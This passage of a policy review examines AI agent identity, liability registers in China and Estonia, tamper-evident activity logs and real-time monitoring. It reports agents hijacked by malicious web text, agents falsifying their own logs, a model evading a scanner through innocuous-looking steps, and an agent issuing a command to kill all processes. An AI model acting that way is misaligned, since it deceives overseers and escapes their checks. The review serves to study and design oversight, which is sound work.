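*AI Identity* describes five gaps in the standards and technology as a whole. The first is long delegation chains. Second, no one can verify whether an agent's actions reflect what its user wanted. Third, a credential cannot prove that its holder is a single agent that nobody has hijacked or copied. Fourth, many organisations cannot see the agents they should be governing, and strict identity rules may drive employees to run unapproved agents outside the company's systems. Fifth, checking every action of a large number of agents could become expensive.

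The review argues that more engineering alone will not close these gaps. That seems too pessimistic about delegation, where ordinary, if slow, standards work could supply the missing token format and vocabulary. The argument is more convincing about intent, because a signature can show that the workshop agent ordered 400 boxes but not that anyone wanted them.

### What a valid identifier proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key for a public key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the request. A valid delegated credential adds that the issuer granted the agent a certain permission. Together they establish the request's origin and the agent's authority, provided that the supplier trusts the issuer and the private keys have not been stolen.

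An agent's key and credential do not prove that it will behave safely or that its instructions are unchanged. An agent may read malicious text on a web page and start following that text instead of its user's instructions. Its key, credential and model stay the same, so every check still succeeds. Otsuka and colleagues mention a proposal to build a fingerprint of the model into the agent's identity, so that replacing the model would invalidate the identity. The fingerprint would not detect an agent hijacked by malicious text, because the model has not been replaced.

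A web address also does not identify a legally responsible person. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators who want others to recognise them, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that reputation systems likewise work only if agents cannot return under a new identity. Registers that link agents to their owners are one response.

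The more reliably an identifier connects an agent's actions, the more it can reveal about the user. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline, the hotel and the clinic all see the same identifier, they could combine what they each know about that person. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, and Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. For example, a private buyer's bank could vouch for a payment of up to €3,000 and disclose the buyer's name only in a dispute. This would hide the buyer's identity from the shop, but not from the bank.

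### Which limits identification can replace

A blanket ban on automated access is the clearest example of a hard cap that identification could replace. A supplier that can't tell agents apart may block them all because one overloads its website. If agents sign their requests, the supplier can admit known agents, allow each operator, say, 1,000 page views an hour, and block only those that exceed the limit. Signed requests could also replace limits on shared internet addresses, which restrict every customer of a cloud company because of one customer's behaviour. Agents that decline to identify themselves are a separate problem, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent.

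A delegated credential could also replace a rule that only humans may place orders. The supplier could check the €3,000 limit and the deadline itself, so it would accept the agent's order for the pump. The spending cap would still apply, but it would be in a document that the supplier can read instead of in the factory's payment system, and the factory could set it separately for each task.

Some caps exist because an agent could cause more harm than the responsible firm could pay for, as with the small payment firm and the waterworks. Identifying the agent helps much less in these cases.

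## Linking an agent to a person who answers for it

A supplier can't collect a debt from an agent, even one it can identify. Suppose it makes custom valves for an agent whose request passes every check, and nobody pays. If the operator has abandoned the web address that published the agent's key, the supplier has nobody to claim payment from. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that watching an anonymous agent, however closely, does not give a court a defendant.

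### Who should answer

The user is the most obvious person to answer for an agent. Flanagan asks who is responsible when an agent booking a trip exceeds the budget or buys something its user had ruled out. Ats Albre, the president of Estonia's IT industry association, wants to be sure that the person who gave the agent its task remains responsible. In ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, he compares the agent to a robot vacuum cleaner that spreads a dog's mess across the floor, for which the owner has to answer because neither the robot nor the dog can.

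The comparison suits a user who chose the task and could have foreseen the result. It is less fair to a traveller who set a limit of €800 but whose agent paid €1,400 because the deployer misconfigured the payment tool. The traveller can't inspect that tool, while the deployer can repair it and usually has more money. If the model misreads prices for every deployer, the developer is the right party to hold responsible. But a hotel that is owed money doesn't know which of these happened, and it can't investigate three parties over one booking.

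The law could therefore let the hotel claim from one party first and settle later who bears the loss. That party could be the deployer for a consumer's agent, or the factory for a factory's agent, since the factory is easy to find and ordered the goods. Whoever pays could then recover the money from the party at fault, if records show who that was. A draft strategy from Russia's economy ministry calls for rules that would help with this. According to Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами*, the rules would identify the program, its operator and the person for whom it acts, and divide liability for damage.

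A company can also name an employee as the agent's owner. The employee can't pay for a $2 million error, so the company still has to. The owner's job is to look into complaints and correct the agent, which requires the authority to change its instructions and switch it off; without that authority, the owner is only someone to blame when the agent makes an error.

### When an agent outlives its session

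When the head of purchasing approves the order for a pump, she is clearly the person to ask about it. Suppose instead that in March she tells the workshop agent to keep at least 50 boxes of gloves in stock, and in June she leaves the company. In September the agent orders 400 boxes, still following an instruction that she can no longer change.

Responsibility has to move to someone who can still stop the agent. For the supplier, that is the factory. Within the factory, responsibility should belong to a post, such as head of purchasing, so that it passes to the next person who holds the job. The factory can also require the holder to renew the agent's authority every 30 days, so that the agent stops within a month if she leaves and nobody replaces her. Monitoring is a poor substitute for this time limit because it doesn't work when nobody is watching.

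Ending an agent's authority works only if service providers notice. He and colleagues distinguish between checking an agent's credential when it connects, at every call to a service, and on every message. If a supplier checks only at connection, an agent that logged in at 8:00 may keep ordering until the session closes, even if the factory revoked its credential at 9:00. Checking at every call would block the first order after the revocation. The stricter check also leaves a more detailed record of the agent's actions, which helps investigators but reduces the user's privacy.

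### Three kinds of register

Someone has to record which person or company answers for each agent. In an open register, anyone can look this up. That works well for companies, whose identities are mostly public anyway, but it also lets a shop, neighbour or employer who comes across a private person's agent find out whose it is.

When only authorities can query the register, a shop dealing with an agent sees only a code, while the police or a court can find the name behind it. But the register still holds every name next to every agent, so a single thief or curious official could link every agent to a person. Split knowledge divides the record between two organisations so that neither can make that link on its own.

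| | Open register | Register for authorities only | Split knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can connect agent and person? | Anyone | The registrar and authorities with access | An authority that obtains both halves |
| How does a shop pursue a €300 claim? | It looks up the name | It asks an authority to act | It asks an authority, which must approach two organisations |
| What does a thief learn from one database? | What was already public | Who owns each agent | Names without agents, or agents without names |

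Secrecy about who is responsible matters most when claims are small. If an agent cheats 1,000 shops of €300 each, the total loss is €300,000, but each report may seem too small to investigate. If authorities trace one such case in 50, then by the earlier calculation the penalty would have to be €15,000 for each €300 case they trace to make the user take the harm fully into account. He and his colleagues accept that victims can't find out for themselves who is responsible, arguing that any route open to victims would also be open to companies that want to exploit the information.

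### China's split-knowledge scheme

He and colleagues describe a national scheme that links agents to people in this way. For example, a self-employed mechanic in Chengdu might want an agent to buy spare parts.

1. The mechanic opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It redirects him to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks his face and confirms that he is physically present. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but not his name. SIC then issues him a digital identifier. He does this once, however many agents he uses.
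2. He installs SIC's connector, the software through which his agent uses the scheme, on his own computer. The agent has its own pair of keys. SIC registers the public one and issues a credential that ties it to the mechanic's digital identifier. The agent also gets an address, similar to an email address, from the body that runs China's .cn domain.
3. When the agent orders from a shop that requires accountability, the connector creates a fresh proof from the credential. The shop learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, but not which person, and keeps a record of the proof.
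4. If the agent defrauds the shop, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to name the person behind the number. Only the authority ever sees both halves.

For companies, a state database of registered organisations takes over the ministry's role in the first step.

According to He and colleagues, all of these mechanisms exist and worked in internal tests, and the operators planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The paper reports no measurements, and outsiders can't reproduce the system. The first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the other authors work for state bodies involved in the scheme.

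The paper's claims about what the scheme achieves are interpretation. It argues that only reliably tracing an action to a specific person carries legal force, because monitoring, reputation and preventive limits do not compensate a victim. The paper is right that no preventive system stops everything, but having someone to sue can't replace prevention where the harm is too large to pay for, as at the waterworks. The paper also calls the approaches complementary.

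He and colleagues also argue that splitting the record makes abuse by the state more visible, because an authority has to approach two agencies. But while each agency may log its own step, nobody can combine the logs to check a whole trace, because that would require both halves of the record. No technical barrier stops an improper request, and the agencies don't notify the person whom an authority identifies. The researchers concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, and that a cryptographic design requiring several keyholders to cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better. They leave open whether Chinese courts restrain the authorities enough.

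The scheme can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Someone may pay or coerce a stand-in to register, and the trace will correctly identify the stand-in, who neither planned the fraud nor can pay for it. Because the identity check happens only once, one stand-in can answer for any number of agents. Sub-agents that use their parent's connector share its keys, so investigators can find the registered person but not which of that person's agents made the mistake.

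A shop that has been cheated can't ban the mechanic either, since he can return with a new agent and the shop won't recognise him. SIC can block all his agents without revealing his name, but its rules require a formal request from an authorised government agency. The rules do not yet specify which agencies qualify or how he could appeal. The scheme is voluntary under present law, though the pressure to join grows as more services require a credential.

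### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's initial plan combines identification with limits. *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (ERR News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a proposal in June 2026 to give agents official digital identities. An owner could specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a set financial limit.

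The bill that followed lets a person register an additional "agent code", so that information systems can tell the person from the software acting for them. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, stressed that agents would not get identities of their own. A central database would show which agent acts for whom. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes this as a check authorities could make, which would put the scheme in the middle column of the table. Shops and banks could tell the person from the agent only if they recognised the code.

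The ministry originally planned for companies to register agents too, and for one person to be able to have several. It has dropped both ideas for now, so the scheme would start with private individuals, each limited to one agent. That limit would reduce the damage from stand-ins. But the factory could not register its workshop agent, even though company agents are more likely to keep running after the employees who started them have left.

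The government allowed only 12 days for consultation on the draft, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, though the Government Office did. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. ERR News reported that the company called the text deficient and contradictory, and dangerous to adopt in that form.

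In ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht*, Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, says the main danger is that an agent can present itself as its owner. Estonians can already give an agent their ID card and PIN codes, which let it log in as them and use their full rights. Giving the agent a code in a register doesn't prevent this. Each agent therefore needs its own means of authentication, as secure as an ID card but tied to a smaller set of rights. Ansper adds that organisations could manage such accounts themselves, so a central register may not be necessary.

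Vahtras replied that legal and technical work were going on in parallel, and that changing the law first would keep it from delaying the technology later. Registration would be voluntary and would not oblige service providers to do anything. If the technical group found secure authentication too complicated or expensive, she said, the amended law would do no harm. Her reply addresses the concern that the law might go unused, but not Ansper's concern that a system might be built with weaker security than an ID card and that people would then trust it with all their powers.

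Estonia's cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026 (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). It still needs the approval of parliament, the Riigikogu, to become law. The stated aims include making agents' actions safe and controllable and linking them to a specific person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). A code can provide the link, but safety and control depend on the authentication and limits that Estonia has yet to design.

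### Eighteen days without a model

Missing identity information can also make a limit much broader than intended. The trade publication Biometric Update reports in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were reportedly concerned about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

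The directive concerned human users, but a service provider could face the same problem with agents. Suppose a regulator orders a bank to block one deployer's agents after a series of wrong payments. If 30 of the 1,000 agents using the bank belong to that deployer and the bank can't tell which, it has to stop all 1,000. A register linking agents to their deployers would let the other 970 continue.

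The register would have to contain the right information, however, because names alone would not have shown Anthropic who was a US citizen. Biometric Update points out that decisions about access to advanced AI require sensitive data, such as nationality, employer and professional credentials. It also says the episode raised questions about the government's evidence and how anyone could review it. Better identity data would have spared US users the shutdown, but it would also have made it easier to exclude foreign users on evidence they couldn't challenge.

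### What the link reveals

Information about a person's agent is information about that person, as in Flanagan's example of the flight to a job interview. Hiding the user's name therefore protects them only partly. In the Chinese scheme, an agent has the same public address everywhere, so shops could pool their records of it. An agent that books appointments for one household will soon reveal whose it is, as He and colleagues acknowledge. SIC can also group all of one person's agents into a single profile. Giving each agent a different reference number would prevent this grouping but make the agents harder to trace and block.

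People can guard against misuse more easily if they know who has looked them up. A separate Estonian bill would require state bodies to show people when their data has been viewed. ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi* reports that 22 databases already do this voluntarily and that the bill would add about 300. The bill would also cover the police, although people under investigation would be told only after the proceedings end. If the rule applied to the agent register, an official who looked up someone's agent out of curiosity would leave a record that the person could see.

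How much a register should reveal depends on which limit it is meant to replace. A supplier that demands advance payment from every agent could offer credit to the factory's agent if an open register names the factory, because the supplier can then check the factory's accounts. The mechanic's agent proves only that some verified person answers for it, so the supplier can't check that person's finances and would have good reason to keep demanding advance payment, or to cap the credit at a sum it can afford to lose.

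## Keeping records of what an agent did

The factory can answer for its agent's glove order only if someone can reconstruct what happened. The agent's own account is unreliable, so investigators need an activity log that software writes while the agent works.

### What an entry contains

The entry for the glove order might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer couldn't tell without it |
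|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:42:07 | Whether the order came before or after a change of instructions |
| Agent instance | Workshop agent, version 3.2, copy 7 | Which of ten running copies to stop |
| Authority | Credential 118 from the factory's login system: buy supplies, up to €5,000 an order | Whether the agent had permission to spend this much |
| Action | Order 400 boxes of gloves at €8 each | How large the mistake was |
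| Target | A glove supplier's order page | Where to return the boxes |
| Result | Supplier accepted order 8841 for €3,200 | Whether the order went through |
| Parent task | Task 52, "keep plenty in stock", from a colleague in purchasing | Whose instruction to change |

An IETF working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), as AIMS. The adopted text (IETF, 2026) sets a minimum for each log entry, including the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the time and a reference number. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met the minimum could show that the workshop agent had placed an authorised order for gloves without showing that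 it had ordered 400 boxes.

Recording the parent task matters when an agent splits a job into small steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. If the agent bought the gloves in 20 orders of 20 boxes, each entry would look harmless, but a reviewer who could group the entries by task would see the total.

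Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller entry that separates the action the model proposed from the command that actually ran and includes the approval prompt a person saw. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, advises developers to log reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Logged reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but the web page the agent read and the order it sent are better evidence.

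### The factory's log and the supplier's log

The deployer can log everything the agent does. But a service provider, as Chan and colleagues note, sees only the requests that reach its own service. If the agent bought 20 boxes from each of 20 suppliers, no supplier would notice anything unusual.

Unlike the factory, the supplier knows what its server received and what the warehouse shipped. It can also see whether agents from 50 other customers placed strange orders on the same morning, which would suggest a fault in a model they share. The same fault would look like one bad instruction to someone who had only the factory's log.

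The two logs can be combined only if both companies store the same reference number for each order. The Singapore Consensus gives the job of keeping trails consistent to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. The factory and its supplier don't share an operator, so they would have to agree on the reference number in their contract. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address.

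Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Three systems keep logs: the agent's software, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway through which every external email passes. For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment, and the permission server's log shows that a person approved them beforehand. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the permission server has no record of approval. This email disproves the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. The agent's log alone would have appeared to support the claim, and the gateway's log would have shown only that the email was sent.

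For a third email, the server's log for that hour is lost. Zhao classifies this email as undecidable, since the missing record doesn't prove that the email wasn't approved. To prove the firm's claim, an auditor would need a matching approval for every email in the gateway's log.

### How much detail to keep

Chan and colleagues describe a range from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a complete record of everything it does, and suggest recording more detail for riskier work. A company can decide how much to record by asking how much harm the action could cause and whether another company's record could fill a gap.

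| Agent's action | Reasonable level of detail |
|---|---|
| Reads supplier catalogues | Daily totals for each site and a small random sample |
| Orders routine supplies | All seven fields in the example above |
| Moves clients' money | All seven fields, the full request and reply, and a copy of whatever the agent read beforehand |

People choose a record's level of detail before they know which action will matter. Daily totals, for example, would not help anyone trace a bad payment to a malicious instruction on a catalogue page. A deployer could therefore keep full records for a week, then reduce them to the chosen level unless someone has reported a problem.

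Storage is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Suppose a deployer handles 1 million runs a day with 200 actions each, and every entry takes 2 kilobytes:

1,000,000 × 200 × 2 kB = 400 gigabytes a day.

Over 183 days, roughly the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems, this comes to about 73 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte per month, storing that much costs around $1,800 a month. Two kilobytes per entry is also a fairly high estimate, since entries took 512 bytes each in the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

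Copies of what the agent read are much larger. If one action in 20 involves a 200-kilobyte page and the deployer keeps every copy, the copies add 2,000 gigabytes a day, five times as much as all the ordinary entries.

### Detecting changes to a log

An employee who caused an expensive mistake might want to edit the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable because each entry stores a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents.

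A toy formula for an entry's code multiplies the quantity ordered by 7, adds three times the previous entry's code, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Order | Stored code of the previous entry | This entry's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 pump | 000 | 007 |
| 2 | 400 boxes of gloves | 007 | 821 |
| 3 | 6 filters | 821 | 505 |

Suppose someone changes 400 boxes to 40 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's code gets 7 × 40 + 3 × 7 = 301. The link between entries 1 and 2 still matches, but entry 3 contains 821, so the check between entries 2 and 3 fails.

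The forger could write 301 into entry 3 as well. The code of entry 3 would then change from 505 to 945. If the factory had sent 505 to its bank that evening, the bank's copy would expose the change. If nobody outside the factory had a copy, the forger could recalculate the rest of the chain and every check would pass. In the toy version, a forger could also enter 1,400 boxes, which happens to give 821 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

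Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's code. Sealing the log in batches of 100 events caught all ten. But an operator could still keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show them to different people. The system detected this only when it also published a code for each batch on a public blockchain.

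The projected fee is about 0.23 cents for each published code, so publishing one a minute would cost around $3.30 a day. Someone who took over the computer could still rewrite whatever it had logged since the last published code. Companies that already trust the same third party don't need a blockchain, because they can deposit their codes with that party.

### When the log was wrong from the start

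A valid chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since its code was deposited. It doesn't show that the entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth.

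The software that runs an agent and calls its tools, known as a harness, usually writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness running real agents leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

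Logs can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Across the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Careful reading is not enough to find these faults. When Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records, the AI reader that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

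A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. It covered the traffic between harness and model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. A mechanical comparison of the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed the rules for the comparison before the runs. Each run lasted at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for weeks. The second record was at least as large as the first, so keeping both would bring the deployer's 73 terabytes to about 150.

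Someone other than the agent has to control that second record. An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, as agents under evaluation did in July 2026. The operator may also have a motive to change records, so a draft submitted to the IETF would have an independent custodian hold them, and a court could then check them without the operator's help. The factory's supplier and bank already keep independent records of its orders and payments, but nobody outside the factory has a record of which instructions the agent read.

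### What the log reveals about people

Suppose the workshop agent opens a colleague's sick note while searching a shared folder for a part number. If the deployer logs everything the agent reads, the deployer now has a copy of the note. Chan and colleagues warn that such logs may count as personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They also expect agents to be easier to watch than people, because so much activity passes through a few deployers. A government could demand one company's logs to find out what thousands of people read, bought and wrote.

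Many business customers avoid this risk by contract. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some providers already promised these customers not to log their inputs or outputs. Anthropic departed from that practice in June 2026 by requiring that prompts and responses for its most capable models be kept for at least 30 days. It would then delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping them longer.

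Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) kept the company's promise not to store prompts or responses, but acknowledged that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's proposed system would look for patterns of misuse and send the company a narrow warning signal without the underlying text. Anthropic then announced an option to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that this reversal came less than three months after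 the original rule, though Anthropic still lists 30 days as the default retention period.

These designs protect customers from the developer, but they help less when a customer's agent has harmed someone else. The customer then controls the evidence and may have a reason to delete it. The developer might block the account after receiving a warning signal, but the victim couldn't learn from that signal what the agent did.

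Chan and colleagues suggest restricting what readers of a log can see. A regulator might receive only totals, or individual records without names. It could obtain identifiable records by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Each restriction has a drawback. Totals can show that a hiring agent rejects older applicants more often, but applicants can't tell from them whether they have a claim. A person whose agent's activities are distinctive may be identifiable even without a name. Requiring a compelling need preserves the most evidence, but the full record still exists and could be stolen.

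Encryption can limit such access to the entries under investigation. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that encrypts each entry's contents with a separate key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The hash chain contains only codes and basic details such as the tool and the time, so destroying the keys makes the contents unreadable without breaking the chain. The deployer must also destroy the batch's master key, because anyone who obtains it can recreate the others. The researchers leave open whether destroying the keys would satisfy the GDPR.

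### Short retention and slow harms

Deleting logs early is the simplest protection, because nobody can steal or demand a record that no longer exists, but it also destroys evidence of harms that take months to detect. Suppose an employer's agent invites 20 per cent of younger applicants to interview but only 15 per cent of equally qualified older ones. With 100 applicants in each group a month, the difference after 30 days is about five people, which could easily be chance. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 900 applicants in each group, or nine months of records, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

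Chan and colleagues add that some effects appear only after an agent has stopped running, and that investigators may have to combine its log with its successor's. Otherwise, if the employer replaced its agent every quarter, it might never collect enough evidence about any one of them.

The employer can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. For the test, it needs only each applicant's age group and relevant qualifications, the decision and the agent's version. It could keep these without names for several years and delete the application letters after a few months. But this works only for harms that someone has thought of. If people later suspected that the agent rejected applicants who mentioned a disability in their letters, the employer would no longer have the letters to check.

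### Which limits records can replace

Good records can most easily replace a rule that a person must approve every routine step. If a run has 200 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, the person would spend 33 minutes per run on approvals and would probably soon stop reading the requests. Zhao makes a similar point about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and recommends approving a defined batch of actions once. The head of purchasing could approve up to 60 boxes of gloves and a list of common parts for the week, then compare the suppliers' records with that approval on Friday. The batch still has a cap, and a supplier that checks the credential would refuse an order for 400 boxes.

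A deployer might also lift a ban on sub-agents for work that is easy to undo, if every log entry identifies the running copy of the agent and its parent task.

A log is useful only if someone reads it, because storing an entry doesn't change what the agent does next. If people open the log only after a complaint, it can help victims who have noticed the harm, but not job applicants who never learn why an agent rejected them. Someone also has to check the log when nobody has complained, and its volume makes that hard. The deployer with 1 million runs a day produces 200 million entries a day. Reading them all, at ten seconds each, would take about 69,000 people working eight-hour days.

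Seven people could read a random sample of one entry in 10,000 and would soon find common mistakes. But a fault that affects one entry in a million would appear in their sample only about once every 50 days, by which time it would have happened 10,000 times.

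## Monitoring agents while they act

Software can check all 200 million of the deployer's daily entries while the agents are still working, which gives someone a chance to stop a bad order before the supplier ships it. Chan and colleagues point out that this real-time monitoring doesn't require storing anything. A messaging app can delete an abusive message as it arrives without keeping a copy of the chat, and a deployer that has promised not to keep logs can monitor agents in the same way.

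### From signal to intervention

Suppose the workshop agent is about to order 400 boxes of gloves. A monitor would handle the order in five steps:

1. Collect the signal. The agent's software passes the proposed order to the monitor, together with the instruction "keep plenty in stock".
2. Apply a rule or a reviewing model. A rule might compare the order with a fixed number, such as 100 boxes. A reviewing model is a second AI model that reads the order and the instruction and judges whether the instruction covers the order.
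3. Flag. If the order breaks the rule or the reviewing model objects, the monitor creates an alert.
4. Decide. Software or a person determines whether the alert is justified.
5. Intervene. The deployer cancels the order, asks the head of purchasing or pauses the agent.

A rule is predictable and takes little computation, but it would stop 400 boxes even if the factory needed them, and it would allow 99 boxes every day. A reviewing model can take the circumstances into account, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

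### Reporting an action or holding it

A reporting monitor sends an alert but lets the agent continue. The glove order reaches the supplier at 10:42, and the head of purchasing reads the alert at 11:15, soon enough to cancel the order. The alert would come too late if the agent had emailed one supplier's confidential prices to another. A blocking monitor would hold that email until software or a person cleared it. However, every action it checks has to wait, and each false alarm stops useful work.

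OpenAI and Anthropic both use blocking monitors in their programming agents. OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can change only certain files and has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews each request to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas with manual approval users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

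The reviewer had to check only 7 per cent of the actions because a hard cap, the sandbox, restricted the rest. The reviewer also receives no information about what happens inside the sandbox. It can replace most approval requests but not the sandbox, so the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, recommends it as a complement to good sandbox design.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mode in the company's agent, Claude Code. The agent may read files and edit the current project freely, while a reviewing model checks most other actions before they run. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm usually leads to only one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the run.

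Checking actions one at a time can miss a plan that spans several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the agent. The user can then inspect the run and let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

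OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught the first time. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity, but one was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out.

### Clear rules and slow harms

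A real-time monitor can use only the information available at that moment, so Chan and colleagues expect it to work best for clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools, a ban on disclosing sensitive data or a usage cap. It can also flag activity that would make a failure more serious, such as an agent starting many sub-agents or connecting to many physical systems at once.

Some harms are visible only when many agents are observed together. Suppose five glove manufacturers use pricing agents, and all five raise their prices by 3 per cent within an hour. A monitor at any one company would see an ordinary price increase. Chan and colleagues suggest using agent identifiers to track such groups and flagging prices that move together. But someone would have to collect the data from five competitors and choose a threshold that separates price increases caused by collusion from those caused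 by a rise in the cost of rubber.

Delayed harms are even harder to catch in real time. Even a better monitor could not flag the hiring agent's bias on the first day, because the evidence builds up over months of decisions, so the employer still needs logs and someone to analyse them.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Even clear violations are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose a deployer's agents take 1 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

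- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in 112 is real. If each takes five minutes to review, the 1,009 daily alerts require 84 hours of work, or about 11 people. Each reviewer would find a real problem less than once a day on average, and one who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would remove 900 false alerts, whereas catching all 10 harmful actions would add only one true alert.

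People become careless when they have to approve many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks, during which each received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

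The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people whose job is to review alerts might do better. But reviewers who recognised only 13.6 per cent of the nine true alerts would stop about one harmful action a day.

A second review can reduce the number of alerts that reach a person. In auto mode, a fast check errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons carefully about whatever that check flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage lowered the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. If a second stage had the same proportional effect on the 1,009 alerts, about 47 false alerts and eight true ones would remain, so about one in seven would be real. One person could check them all in under five hours, but one more harmful action would be missed.

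Ranking alerts by severity also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra, the company's most capable released model, continued 54,218 past programming tasks. A monitor rated any misconduct on a scale up to 4, and gave 13.6 per cent of the tasks, about 7,400, a 1 or 2 for less serious problems. Only 34 tasks reached level 3, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A person can investigate 34 cases thoroughly, but will miss serious ones that the monitor rated too low.

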